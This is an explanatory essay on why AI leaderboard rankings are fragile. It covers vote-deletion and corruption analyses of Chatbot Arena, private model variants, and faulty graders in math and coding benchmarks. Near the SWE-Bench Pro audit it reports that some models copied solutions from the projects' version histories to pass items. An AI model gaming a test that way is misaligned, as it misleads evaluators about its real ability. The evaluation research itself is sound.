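HELM has used both approaches. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) ranked models by mean win rate because the tasks used different metrics, such as accuracy or, for translation, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. They considered an average easy to understand but doubted that averaging different metrics makes sense. They also acknowledged that a win rate means little without the list of models compared.

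Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, switched from mean win rate to mean scores for its HELM Capabilities leaderboard in March 2025. It said that mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and that small changes in task scores can reverse ranks. On a crowded leaderboard, a small gain can move a model past many others at once. If a tenth of the models score less than one point above a given model on a task, one extra point raises its win rate on that task by ten percentage points.

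Stanford CRFM had also made the scores in HELM Capabilities more comparable by rescaling WildBench from 1–10 to 0–1. The other four tasks use a form of accuracy. CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores.

The first HELM Capabilities results also showed that one task can largely determine which model has the highest mean score. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Stanford CRFM attributes Gemini's position mainly to its high score on Omni-MATH, a mathematics test. Claude scored highest on two tasks, and two other models led the remaining two. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes voting rules for benchmarks, warns about top-ranked models that dominate only on outlier tasks.

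The lead of 0.005 in the mean of five tasks corresponds to 0.025 on a single task, which is 25 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH items or about 11 of the 448 GPQA items. A grading fault affecting one of the two models on that many items could erase the lead.

When models are ranked by their mean score, the choice of tasks can change which model comes first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 55 models on different combinations of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, an older language benchmark, and found that six of them could come first, depending on the combination.

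### One fault in many tasks

The case for ordinal rules is strongest when each fault affects only one task. Suppose the small example has no leak, but tasks 1, 3 and 5 share an answer parser that wrongly rejects some of X's answers. This lowers X's score by four points on each of these tasks.

| Rule | Result with the shared fault |
|---|---|
| Mean | X 67.6, Y 67, Z 65 |
| Median | **Y 67**, X 66, Z 62 |
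| Borda count | **Y 6**, X 5, Z 4 |
| Mean win rate | **Y 60%**, X 50%, Z 40% |
| Pairwise majority | **Y beats X 3–2 and Z 3–2** |
| Kemeny consensus | **Y**, X, Z |

Now only the mean still puts X first. It responds to the total size of the errors, which is 12 points here, compared with the 20 points added by the leak. The ordinal rules respond to the number of places that change, and four points are enough to move X below Y on all three tasks. A large error on one task is therefore more likely to distort the mean than the ordinal rules, while the reverse is true of a small error on many tasks. A large error on many tasks can make all of these rules rank the models incorrectly.

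Tasks in real suites often share parts that can fail. In HELM Capabilities, MMLU-Pro and GPQA use the same prompt template, and regular expressions (text-matching rules) extract the answers to both. The original rule for GPQA missed correct answers in unexpected formats, such as bold type. Stanford CRFM noticed this and changed the rule. Otherwise, a model that used such formats could have lost two of the five votes. WildBench and Omni-MATH both use panels of three judge models, so a fault in judging could affect another two votes. A model that beats its rival on four of the five tasks would lose its majority if either fault reversed two of its wins.

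In HELM Lite, one cause did affect several tasks. Its scoring was strict about format, and models sometimes lost points for correct answers in the wrong form. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4, and Liang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 Turbo's weaker ability to follow instructions. They defend the strictness because a program that uses a model's output may need an exact format. But for someone comparing how much the models know, the penalty is a differential fault that mean win rate does not remove.

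The subjects of MMLU are even less independent. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes standardised prompts for all 57 subjects. Standard prompts make scores easier to compare, but a prompt that puts one model at a disadvantage could do so in every subject. Leaks can also affect every subject, since accidentally including a copy of the whole benchmark in the training data leaks all 57 together. The requirement of 44.5 subjects under mean win rate is high if a developer has to obtain each subject separately, but a single copy of the benchmark would meet it.

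Two tasks can also rank models in almost the same way even when neither task is faulty. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of several thousand models on six benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro. Removing MMLU-Pro left the overall order much the same, but the leader fell to fourth place. When the researchers gave the six benchmarks random weights, the leader changed in 38% of 10,000 trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. With weights close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of trials.

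As Oh argues, adding more tasks of the same kind does not reliably solve the problem, because tasks in one benchmark often share data sources, design choices and evaluation methods. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks for AI agents instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Advantages that a model has on only one benchmark then tend to average out. However, if all nine benchmarks run in the same harness, a harness fault can still affect the results of every task. Anyone calculating how many tasks could reverse a ranking should therefore first group the tasks by prompt, parser, judge and data source, and count each group as a single cluster.

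## Rankings built from pairwise votes

Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes instead of an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer or for a tie. Each vote is one item and compares only two models, so the platform needs a way to rank models that were seldom or never compared directly.

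### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also works for sports. It gives each AI model i a score θ_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, a gap of 0.1 means 52.5%, and a gap of 1 means 73%. The platform counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, then chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It then rescales the scores for display, which leaves the order unchanged.

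At the best-fitting scores, each model's actual number of wins equals the number predicted from its opponents. Unlike a plain win rate, the score therefore accounts for how strong those opponents were. Upsets also have a large influence on it. If a model with a 95% chance of beating a weak rival loses, it falls 0.95 wins short of the prediction, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. A careless vote for the weak model therefore pulls the strong model's score down almost twice as hard as a loss in an even match.

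### The votes behind first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. This is a reversal count for deletions. Trying every set is impossible, since there are more than 10^194 ways to pick 57 votes out of 57,000. Their method uses an approximation to find promising votes and then checks the result exactly:

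1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take the leader and its closest rival.
3. Give every vote a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the gap between the two scores changes as the weight of each vote changes. This rate is the vote's influence.
4. Select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most. The predicted gap without them is the original gap minus the sum of their influences.
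5. Delete these votes, fit the model again and see whether the order has really changed. If it has not, move on to the next closest rival.

Checking first place and the top five takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Because of the last step, every reversal the method reports is real. It can still miss some, because votes that each seem to have little effect alone may have a large effect together. The counts below are therefore upper limits on the true minimum.

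| Platform | Who judged | Votes | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | Users | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Judge model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

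These counts describe old rankings, not today's leaderboard. The Chatbot Arena user votes come from a dataset released in 2024 that covers 64 models. Its top two were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, versions of GPT-4 from November 2023 and January 2024. MT-Bench compares only six models, with GPT-4 first and Claude-v1 second.

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a user preferred a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7B, to one of the two GPT-4 versions. Removing these votes moves the runner-up into first place, although the paper is inconsistent about which version was the runner-up. One user had asked how to write Python code that others can install, and chose Vicuna's answer even though it broke off before the end. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better in both cases. In the MIT News article *Study: Platforms that rank the latest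 LLMs can be unreliable*, the study's senior author, Tamara Broderick, said that such users may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or been unsure.

Changing the top model on MT-Bench took far more deletions. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reason. But a wide gap between GPT-4 and Claude-v1 could also explain it, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The size of the gap clearly matters in other data. For example, deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team.

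### Why more votes do not always help

The influence method comes from economics research. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, used it to look for small groups of observations that decide the conclusions of published studies. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, a single observation out of 16,500 determined the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. They show that such fragility can occur in large samples, without gross outliers and even when the statistical model is exactly right.

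Random error shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of deleting a fixed share of the data does not. If σ measures the noise in the data and N is the number of observations, the standard error is σ/√N. Deleting the most influential 1% of observations moves the estimate by roughly σ times a constant, whatever N is. A result that is small compared with σ is therefore fragile even if it is many standard errors from zero.

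Suppose model A wins 51% of its votes against model B and there are no ties. With 1,000 votes, A leads by 510 to 490, and deleting 21 of A's wins puts B ahead. With 100,000 votes, reversing the lead takes 2,001 deletions. The larger sample reduces the standard error of A's win rate from 1.6 percentage points to 0.16, so the lead is highly significant, but deleting just over 2% of the votes still reverses it.

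More votes protect against a fixed number of mistakes, because two wrong clicks can't undo a lead of 2,000 votes. Like larger benchmarks, they don't protect against faults that occur at a constant rate and favour one model. If two models are equally good, as the two GPT-4 versions may nearly have been, no number of votes can correctly rank one above the other.

### Dropped, added and flipped votes

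Deletion is only one way in which the data could have been different. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the influence method to votes that someone adds or flips. For an added vote, they calculate the effect of raising its weight from 0 to 1. A flip is equivalent to dropping a vote and adding its opposite. They looked for changes to first place that involved at most 5% as many votes as the dataset contains:

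| Platform | Dropped | Flipped | Added, with any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users) | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena (judge model) | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench (experts) | 92 | 46 | None found |

On MT-Bench and Vision Arena, flipping a vote has exactly twice the effect of dropping one, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

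The search can miss much smaller sets of votes. It needed 179 deletions on WebDev Arena, where Huang and colleagues had found a set of 18. The missing entries in the last column are probably also search failures, since several hundred extra votes for the runner-up should have as much effect as 12 flips. A low count proves that a ranking is fragile, but a high or missing count is only weak evidence that it is robust.

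Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to move far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. On Chatbot Arena, flipping one vote swaps the models in 22nd and 23rd place, and flipping 12 puts the lower-ranked model far enough ahead to pass the stricter test.

### Near-ties and unlikely deletions

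A near-tie is easy to reverse, and the two most damaging votes out of 57,477 are unlikely to be exactly the ones that are wrong. Some of Huang and colleagues' results support this objection. When they deleted 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset, the leader stayed first every time except in the users' votes on Chatbot Arena, where it stayed first 77 of the 100 times. When they removed all votes involving the runner-up from that dataset, the number of deletions needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. Few users would lose much by choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal versions of GPT-4.

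The near-tie explains only part of the fragility. Even without the models in second to fifth place, deleting 63 votes, or about 0.1% of the total, would change the leader. Confidence intervals are meant to identify near-ties, but they do not fully solve the problem. The platform also calculates ranks in which a model falls below another only if their intervals do not overlap. Under this rule, deleting 29 votes changes which models share first place on Chatbot Arena. On WebDev Arena, one model held first place alone until 160 of the 10,501 votes were deleted.

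Random deletions also leave out faults that favour one model, and attackers, who can watch the leaderboard and choose when to act.

### Certifying a lead against corrupted votes

Searching for influential votes can show that a ranking is fragile, but not that it is robust. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) instead calculates a *corruption tolerance*, a number of corrupted votes that a claim is guaranteed to withstand.

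Their method imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on A in every vote between A and B. Let W be 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie. Each vote multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(W − ½),

where λ, a number between 0 and 2, sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the money by 1.1, a loss by 0.9 and a tie by 1. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For α = 5%, reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that A is better, provided that all the votes are genuine.

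Corrupted votes can inflate the winnings, but only by a limited amount each. If the gambler now has K dollars, the tolerance is

log(αK)/c, rounded down,

where c is the most that one corrupted vote can add to the logarithm of the money. A forged vote is an extra win for A, so its cost is c = log(1 + λ/2). An altered vote can turn a real loss into a win. This removes a factor of 1 − λ/2 as well as adding one of 1 + λ/2, so c = log[(1 + λ/2)/(1 − λ/2)]. With λ = 0.2, the two costs are 0.095 and 0.201, which is why an altered vote counts about twice as much as a forged one.

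Suppose A wins 600 votes and loses 400. The logarithm of the gambler's money is 600 × log 1.1 + 400 × log 0.9 = 15.0. Subtracting log 20, the evidence needed without any corruption, leaves 12.0, enough to withstand 126 forged votes or 60 altered ones. Counting A's lead gives higher limits of 199 forged or 99 altered votes, but these limits only cover who would have won these 1,000 votes without corruption. The tolerance is lower because it supports a claim about the models, so it must also allow for random error. In practice, Khosravi and Huo combine 14 bet sizes, because large bets give a result sooner and small bets lead to higher tolerances in the long run.

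The claim is that A has had an advantage over B at some point. If the models' chances of winning are stable, this means that A is better. The probability is at least 95% that, throughout the voting, either the claim is correct or more votes than the stated tolerance were corrupted. A related formula covers the claim that A has led on average so far.

An ordinary confidence interval does not give this protection. In simulated attacks on real votes, a burst of 400 forged votes made a standard 95% interval, recalculated every 50 votes, support a false order in at least 98% of trials. The tolerance certificates were wrong in at most 2.2% of trials.

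Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Llama-3-70B's lead over Llama-3-8B withstands 2,056 forged or 1,009 altered votes, out of 14,858 votes between the two. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstands only 53 forged votes when that pair is considered alone. If the platform makes claims about every pair at once, each claim requires stronger evidence, and this lead cannot be certified even if no votes are corrupted.

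They also treated each benchmark item as a vote, won by the model that did better on it. They used results for 15 models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and Omni-MATH, published in November 2025, and for 11 models on SWE-bench Verified from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When they compared all pairs at once, they could not certify the order of the top two models on any of the five benchmarks. The most secure lead within any top five was OpenAI's o3 over GPT-5 on Omni-MATH, which holds even if seven items are contaminated. The six best models on SWE-bench Verified scored between 72.8% and 76.8%, and no two of them could be separated even when each pair was compared alone.

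The gaps at the top of the rankings are too small for the number of items, so random error alone prevents a certificate. These results are not evidence that the benchmarks are corrupted or that their rankings are wrong.

### Votes that share a cause

A tolerance of 2,056 votes is less reassuring if one person can cast thousands of votes than if thousands of people would have to make the same mistake independently. Khosravi and Huo warn that their tolerance is measured in votes, not attackers, and recommend reading it alongside the cost of creating an account. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) finds that an attacker could change a voting-based leaderboard that lacked bot protection and other defences. Its researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on countermeasures, including login requirements, and estimate that these make attacks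 much more expensive.

Honest voters can also cause correlated errors. Someone who always prefers long answers will favour the same models in every vote, but the usual confidence intervals treat those votes as independent. The public file of 1.8 million votes includes an anonymised identifier for each voter, so an auditor could remove one voter's votes at a time and see whether the ranking changes, as one can with clusters of benchmark items.

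Votes on similar prompts form clusters too. Suppose A leads B by 5,100 votes to 4,900, and 500 of these votes are on requests for poems, which A wins by 400 to 100. On all other prompts, B leads by 4,800 to 4,700. We would have to delete 201 individual votes for A to reverse its lead, but only one type of prompt. The poem votes may fairly reflect what users want, but a company that needs a model for legal work should probably choose B.

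Repeated prompts are common enough that Chatbot Arena's official calculation discards some of the votes on the most frequent 0.1% of prompts, which removes about 130,000 of the 1.8 million votes. Discarding them limits the influence of exact repeats, but not of different prompts on the same subject. Oyarhoseini and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates also do not capture dependence between votes on related prompts.

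### Private variants and missing models

Even when every vote is genuine, a developer can gain an advantage by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had allowed some companies to do this. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Meta had tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

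Choosing the variant with the highest score inflates that score, even if all the variants are equally good. The highest of 27 independent scores with the same true value is on average about two standard errors above that value. Votes collected after the choice do not have this bias, but earlier votes still bias the published score if they count towards it. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's advantage is real, and the bias may be smaller.

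Khosravi and Huo simulated how trying many model variants affects their certificates. When a developer had one model that was no better than its rival, the method wrongly certified it as better in 3% of trials. When the developer used the best of 27 such models, the error rate rose to 52%. Dividing the allowed error rate α by the number of variants brought the actual rate back down to 2.5%. For a bet size of 0.2, this correction reduces the number of forged votes a certificate can tolerate by about 35, which matters little when a lead is large. But to apply it, the platform has to know how many variants the developer tried.

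Access to the votes and prompts was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In one of their experiments, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such training may make a model better at what these users ask for, but not necessarily at other uses.

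Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which began the study after noticing that one of its own models appeared in few votes on the platform. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the platform's operators rejected the accusations of favouritism. Singh and colleagues recommend setting a public limit on how many private variants a company can have at once, such as three, and permanently publishing every score.

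"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that 205 of the 243 public models had disappeared from the voting without notice, although the platform officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring a model can affect the scores of those that remain, because the Bradley–Terry method links models through shared opponents. The method also assumes that each model's score stays fixed, but a retired model's votes all come from an earlier period, when users may have asked different questions.

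Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured what happens if a platform also deletes all of a retired model's votes. In the 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, the most influential model appeared in 6.2% of the votes. Deleting those votes changed the rank of 28 other models, one of them by ten places.

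## Grading faults that reordered leaderboards

So far, most of the reversals have been hypothetical. People have found real grading faults in popular benchmarks but have seldom recalculated the rankings afterwards. Hugging Face did recalculate the ranking for its Open LLM Leaderboard, where a faulty answer parser had lowered some models' scores far more than others'.

### The parser on the Open LLM Leaderboard

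One of the leaderboard's tasks was MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Five worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to give its final answer in a fixed sentence. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the original grader searched for that sentence, converted the answer into a mathematical expression with the algebra software SymPy, and compared the result with the key.

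A correct answer could fail at any of these steps. Some models introduced the answer with different wording or put it in a box, as mathematicians often do, and the grader failed to extract it. The conversion failed on some intervals, matrices and percentages, and it turned the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 into the number 0. The comparison treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers, and did the same with "k = 1" and "1".

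Hugging Face discovered the problem when it investigated why Qwen models scored much lower than their developers had reported. In February 2025 it announced that it had replaced the grader with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. The largest average gain was 8.27 points, in algebra, where answers are often sets or matrices. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, nearly tripled.

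The fault affected some models more than others because it depended on how they wrote their answers. Regrading changed the top 20 on MATH-Hard substantially. Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, and models derived from Qwen filled most of the places below them, but the top four on the overall leaderboard stayed the same.

The overall score averages six tasks, so any change in the mathematics score changes it by only a sixth as much. A model that leads by one point overall stays ahead unless its rival's mathematics score rises by over six points more than its own. The top four may have had leads too large for the change to overturn, or they may have gained similar amounts.

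Lower down, some models rose by 200 places or more. Only a sixth of a gain in mathematics counts towards the overall score, but that can be enough when thousands of models have similar scores. Suppose a model's mathematics score rises from 10% to 28% while its neighbours gain the average 4.66 points. It gains 13.3 points on them in mathematics and 2.2 points overall. If the 3,751 overall scores were spread evenly over 40 points, the model would pass about 200 others.

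One could defend the old grader, like HELM Lite's strict scoring, because the examples showed the required format, but Hugging Face wanted to measure mathematical ability. The new grader may also make mistakes. One of Hugging Face's own examples shows the new grader reading a boxed 41 as 4, although this could be a misprint.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The faults in SWE-bench Verified are harder to correct because they are in the tests for individual items, each of which needs its own repair. In OpenAI's audit of the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, at least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every problem they reported. The 82 faulty items (59.4%) fell into three groups:

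- In 49 items (35.5%), the tests demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue text, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
- In 26 items (18.8%), the tests covered behaviour that the issue text did not mention. For one item, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The text describes one of them, but the tests check all three.
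- The other 7 items (5.1%) had various other faults.

If no model could pass these 82 items, the highest possible score on the benchmark would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty items would have accounted for most of the gap between that score and 100%. In practice the limit is not strict, since GPT-5.2 passed 31 items that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The company treats this as a sign of contamination.

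The audit was less suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, because such tests are more likely to belong to the 362 items that o3 solved consistently.

OpenAI did not publish a new ranking without the faulty items. Items that every model fails do not affect the order, but a model that produces the name `get_annotation`, by chance or from memorization, passes an item that other models fail with equally good solutions. In the February 2026 results that Khosravi and Huo used, only 20 items separated the first model from the sixth. The 82 faulty items could therefore have determined the order of these models, but checking this would require each model's results on those items.

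OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the prompts, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public items and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classified 200 of these as broken, or 27.4% of the public items. Software engineers, with five reviewing each item, classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

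This audit also found tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's items, while the agents considered it the main problem in 4.1%.

A model can pass items that the engineers considered broken. The best pass rate on the 731 items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 items, in eight months. The engineers left only 482 items off their list of broken items, so the best model must have passed at least 105 that were on it. Weak tests were the main problem in about 69 of the listed items. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 items with some other fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading prompt.

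A model that passes a broken item may have guessed the hidden requirements or had access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Broken items can therefore put one model ahead of another for reasons unrelated to programming ability. However, as with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI did not recalculate the ranking.

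### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Reviews by teams of engineers are too expensive to repeat for every benchmark, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave the job to AI agents in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. In their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent collects the prompt, tests and other files for each item. A second agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, looks for faults and rates them.

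The rating depends on whether most of five experienced developers, given only the prompt, could write a solution that passes the tests. A clear but difficult item has no issue. The issue is minor if the developers could work out the missing information with some effort, for example from documentation, and major if no amount of expertise would help.

The tool found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks, and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The share with major issues was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). In safety benchmarks, about half of the issues concerned grading, which often relies on model judges.

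These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Among the safety benchmarks, the tool found major issues in 115 of 116 items in PrefCleanBench but only 6 of 200 in SAGE-Eval. When nearly every item in a benchmark has a major issue, the most likely cause is something the items share, such as the grader or the prompt template.

A single error can also spread through copying. One question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, shows a fresco of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building it was made for. The answer key lists a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent in Florence. The same wrong answer appears in all three versions of the question.

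Human reviewers checked a sample of the tool's findings from 12 widely used benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% of the major findings, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. If the 73% rate held for all 168 benchmarks, the share of items with a major issue would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. This correction is rough because one item can have several findings, and it leaves out faults the tool missed. On Terminal-Bench 2, the maintainers had independently prepared repairs for 21 problems. The tool found 14 of these problems, or 17 counting partial matches.

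Different audits of the same benchmark also give very different totals. In SWE-Bench Pro, the tool found major issues in 85 items (12%) and only minor ones in another 142. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark that found 15–24% of items unsolvable. OpenAI's engineers had arrived at 34%. In SWE-bench Verified, the tool found major issues in 21 of the 500 items, compared with the 82 faulty items in OpenAI's smaller sample. The auditors probably disagree in part about what counts as a major fault, since one may call an unstated requirement a minor gap while another considers the item broken.

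For these totals, the tool read only the items and their graders. In a second mode, it also reads records of models' attempts, which reveal problems such as a missing program in the test environment. This mode found more major issues, and reviewers fully confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 from SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues used its findings to recalculate two leaderboards. The table shows four of the top 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it:

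| System | All items | Without items that have major issues | Without items that have any issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 1st, 79.2% | 1st, 84.1% | 1st, 90.8% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 5th, 76.8% | 7th, 81.3% | 13th, 87.5% |
| Warp | 11th, 75.6% | 15th, 79.7% | 4th, 88.3% |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15th, 74.8% | 14th, 80.0% | 7th, 88.0% |

The top three kept their places whether Wang and colleagues dropped only the items with major issues or every item with an issue, but the order below them depended on which rule they used. Warp fell four places under the first rule and rose seven under the second.

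Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 items, and its ranking changed more. The leader stayed first under both rules, but when the researchers removed every item with an issue, one system rose from seventh to second and another fell from fifth to twelfth.

### Faults in the audits themselves

The software used in an audit can also have the same kinds of faults as a benchmark. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe the bugs in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They edited the benchmark items and measured how the scores of two small open models changed. Editing the formatting should leave a score much the same, while editing the meaning should usually change it.

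They found five kinds of problem:

- *Edits that had no effect.* On two benchmarks, changes to the labels of the answer options never reached the model, because the scoring program built its prompts separately. The benchmarks would have looked perfectly stable.
- *Unreadable answers.* A parser could read only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong. Changes of format altered the number of answers it could read, so the audit was partly measuring the parser.
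- *Incorrect scoring.* One model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotypes. This looked like excellent fairness, but the program had treated the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer, so the score meant the opposite.
- *Wrong error bars.* One calculation treated the original items and their edited versions as unrelated samples, although they were pairs.
- *Ambiguous results.* BBQ tests whether a model's answers depend on people's demographic group. When the researchers changed the group, one model's answers stayed the same. This could mean that the model was fair or that the test did not work.

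Li and colleagues introduced one of the scoring bugs while repairing the ineffective edits. A new program compared the probabilities of two possible answers, but it received only the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither answer was among them, so the program used a default. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the probabilities.

The study is too small to show how common such bugs are, and Li and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But several of the wrong results looked plausible enough to publish. The researchers recommend that auditors publish a log of every bug, including how they found it and how much the main result changed when they fixed it.

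Published per-item results can also be wrong. Before analysing SWE-bench Verified, Khosravi and Huo checked whether each model's file covered all 500 items and matched its reported score. They kept eleven runs and rejected three. The file for Gemini 3 Pro marked every item as unresolved, although its reported score was 69.6%, or 348 resolved items. The file for Gemini 3.5 Flash covered only 441 items, and GPT-5.2-Codex had no file.

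Without this check, a recalculated ranking would have placed Gemini 3 Pro last with a score of zero. Anyone would probably notice a zero, but 20 wrong entries in a file would be easier to miss. Comparing the total with the reported score would reveal those errors too, unless they cancelled out.

### Bias from removing items

Once auditors identify faulty items, the simplest response is to remove them. Removal changes one model's lead over another if the two passed different numbers of those items.

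On the full SWE-bench Verified, EPAM's system passed six more items than Warp. After every item with an issue was removed, it passed about three fewer, so it must have passed about nine more of the removed items than Warp did. Almost all of this difference comes from items with only minor issues, because EPAM's system was still ahead when Wang and colleagues removed only the items with major issues. The extra passes may be due to lucky guesses or contamination, but they could also reflect real skill, because a minor issue is by definition one that a good developer can resolve.

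Removal also makes a benchmark easier. The percentages in the table imply that Wang and colleagues removed about 100 of the 500 items under the broader rule. The leading system had passed only about a third of those, compared with 91% of the items that remained. Unfair tests would explain the low pass rate, but so would difficult items that the auditor flagged by mistake. The gap between first and fifteenth place shrank from 22 items to 13, so it would take fewer errors among the remaining items to change the order.

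An auditor that sees the models' attempts may be more likely to flag items those models failed. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing the two modes of their tool. On most benchmarks, the mode that reads attempts flagged at least a comparable share of items that the model had passed. The flags therefore do not simply copy the failures, but the auditor could still have a weaker bias toward the models whose attempts it reads.

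Even perfectly accurate auditors can bias a ranking if they examine only one model's failures. Suppose A passes 380 of 500 items and B passes 370. On 40 items the tests are too strict, and by luck A alone passes 20 of them and B alone passes the other 20. These faults cancel, so A's lead of 10 items is fair. If the auditors look only at the items A failed, they remove the 20 faulty ones that B passed. A then has 380 passes out of 480 and B has 350, so the lead grows from 2 percentage points to 6.3, although every item removed was faulty. Rescoring SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's list of faulty items could similarly favour o3 and models that fail the same items, because o3's failures determined which items the engineers saw.

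To compare two models fairly, reviewers could instead examine every item that exactly one of them passes, since only those items affect the difference between their scores. Reviewers should not know which model passed, and they should decide in advance how serious a fault must be to remove an item, since the choice of threshold moved Warp from fifteenth place to fourth.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could selectively drop flagged items to inflate a score. They publish the evidence for each finding and show the results under fixed rules, but do not offer a cleaned leaderboard. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers could then see whether a model's rank depends on the disputed items.

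Repairing items avoids the bias from removal because the benchmark keeps all of them. If the fault is in a shared grader and the models' answers are still available, regrading those answers may be enough. A fault in a prompt or test environment requires every model to attempt the repaired item again. The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers proposed repairs affecting 22 of the benchmark's 89 items, so results from before and after such a change are not directly comparable.

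## Leaked answers that reordered leaderboards

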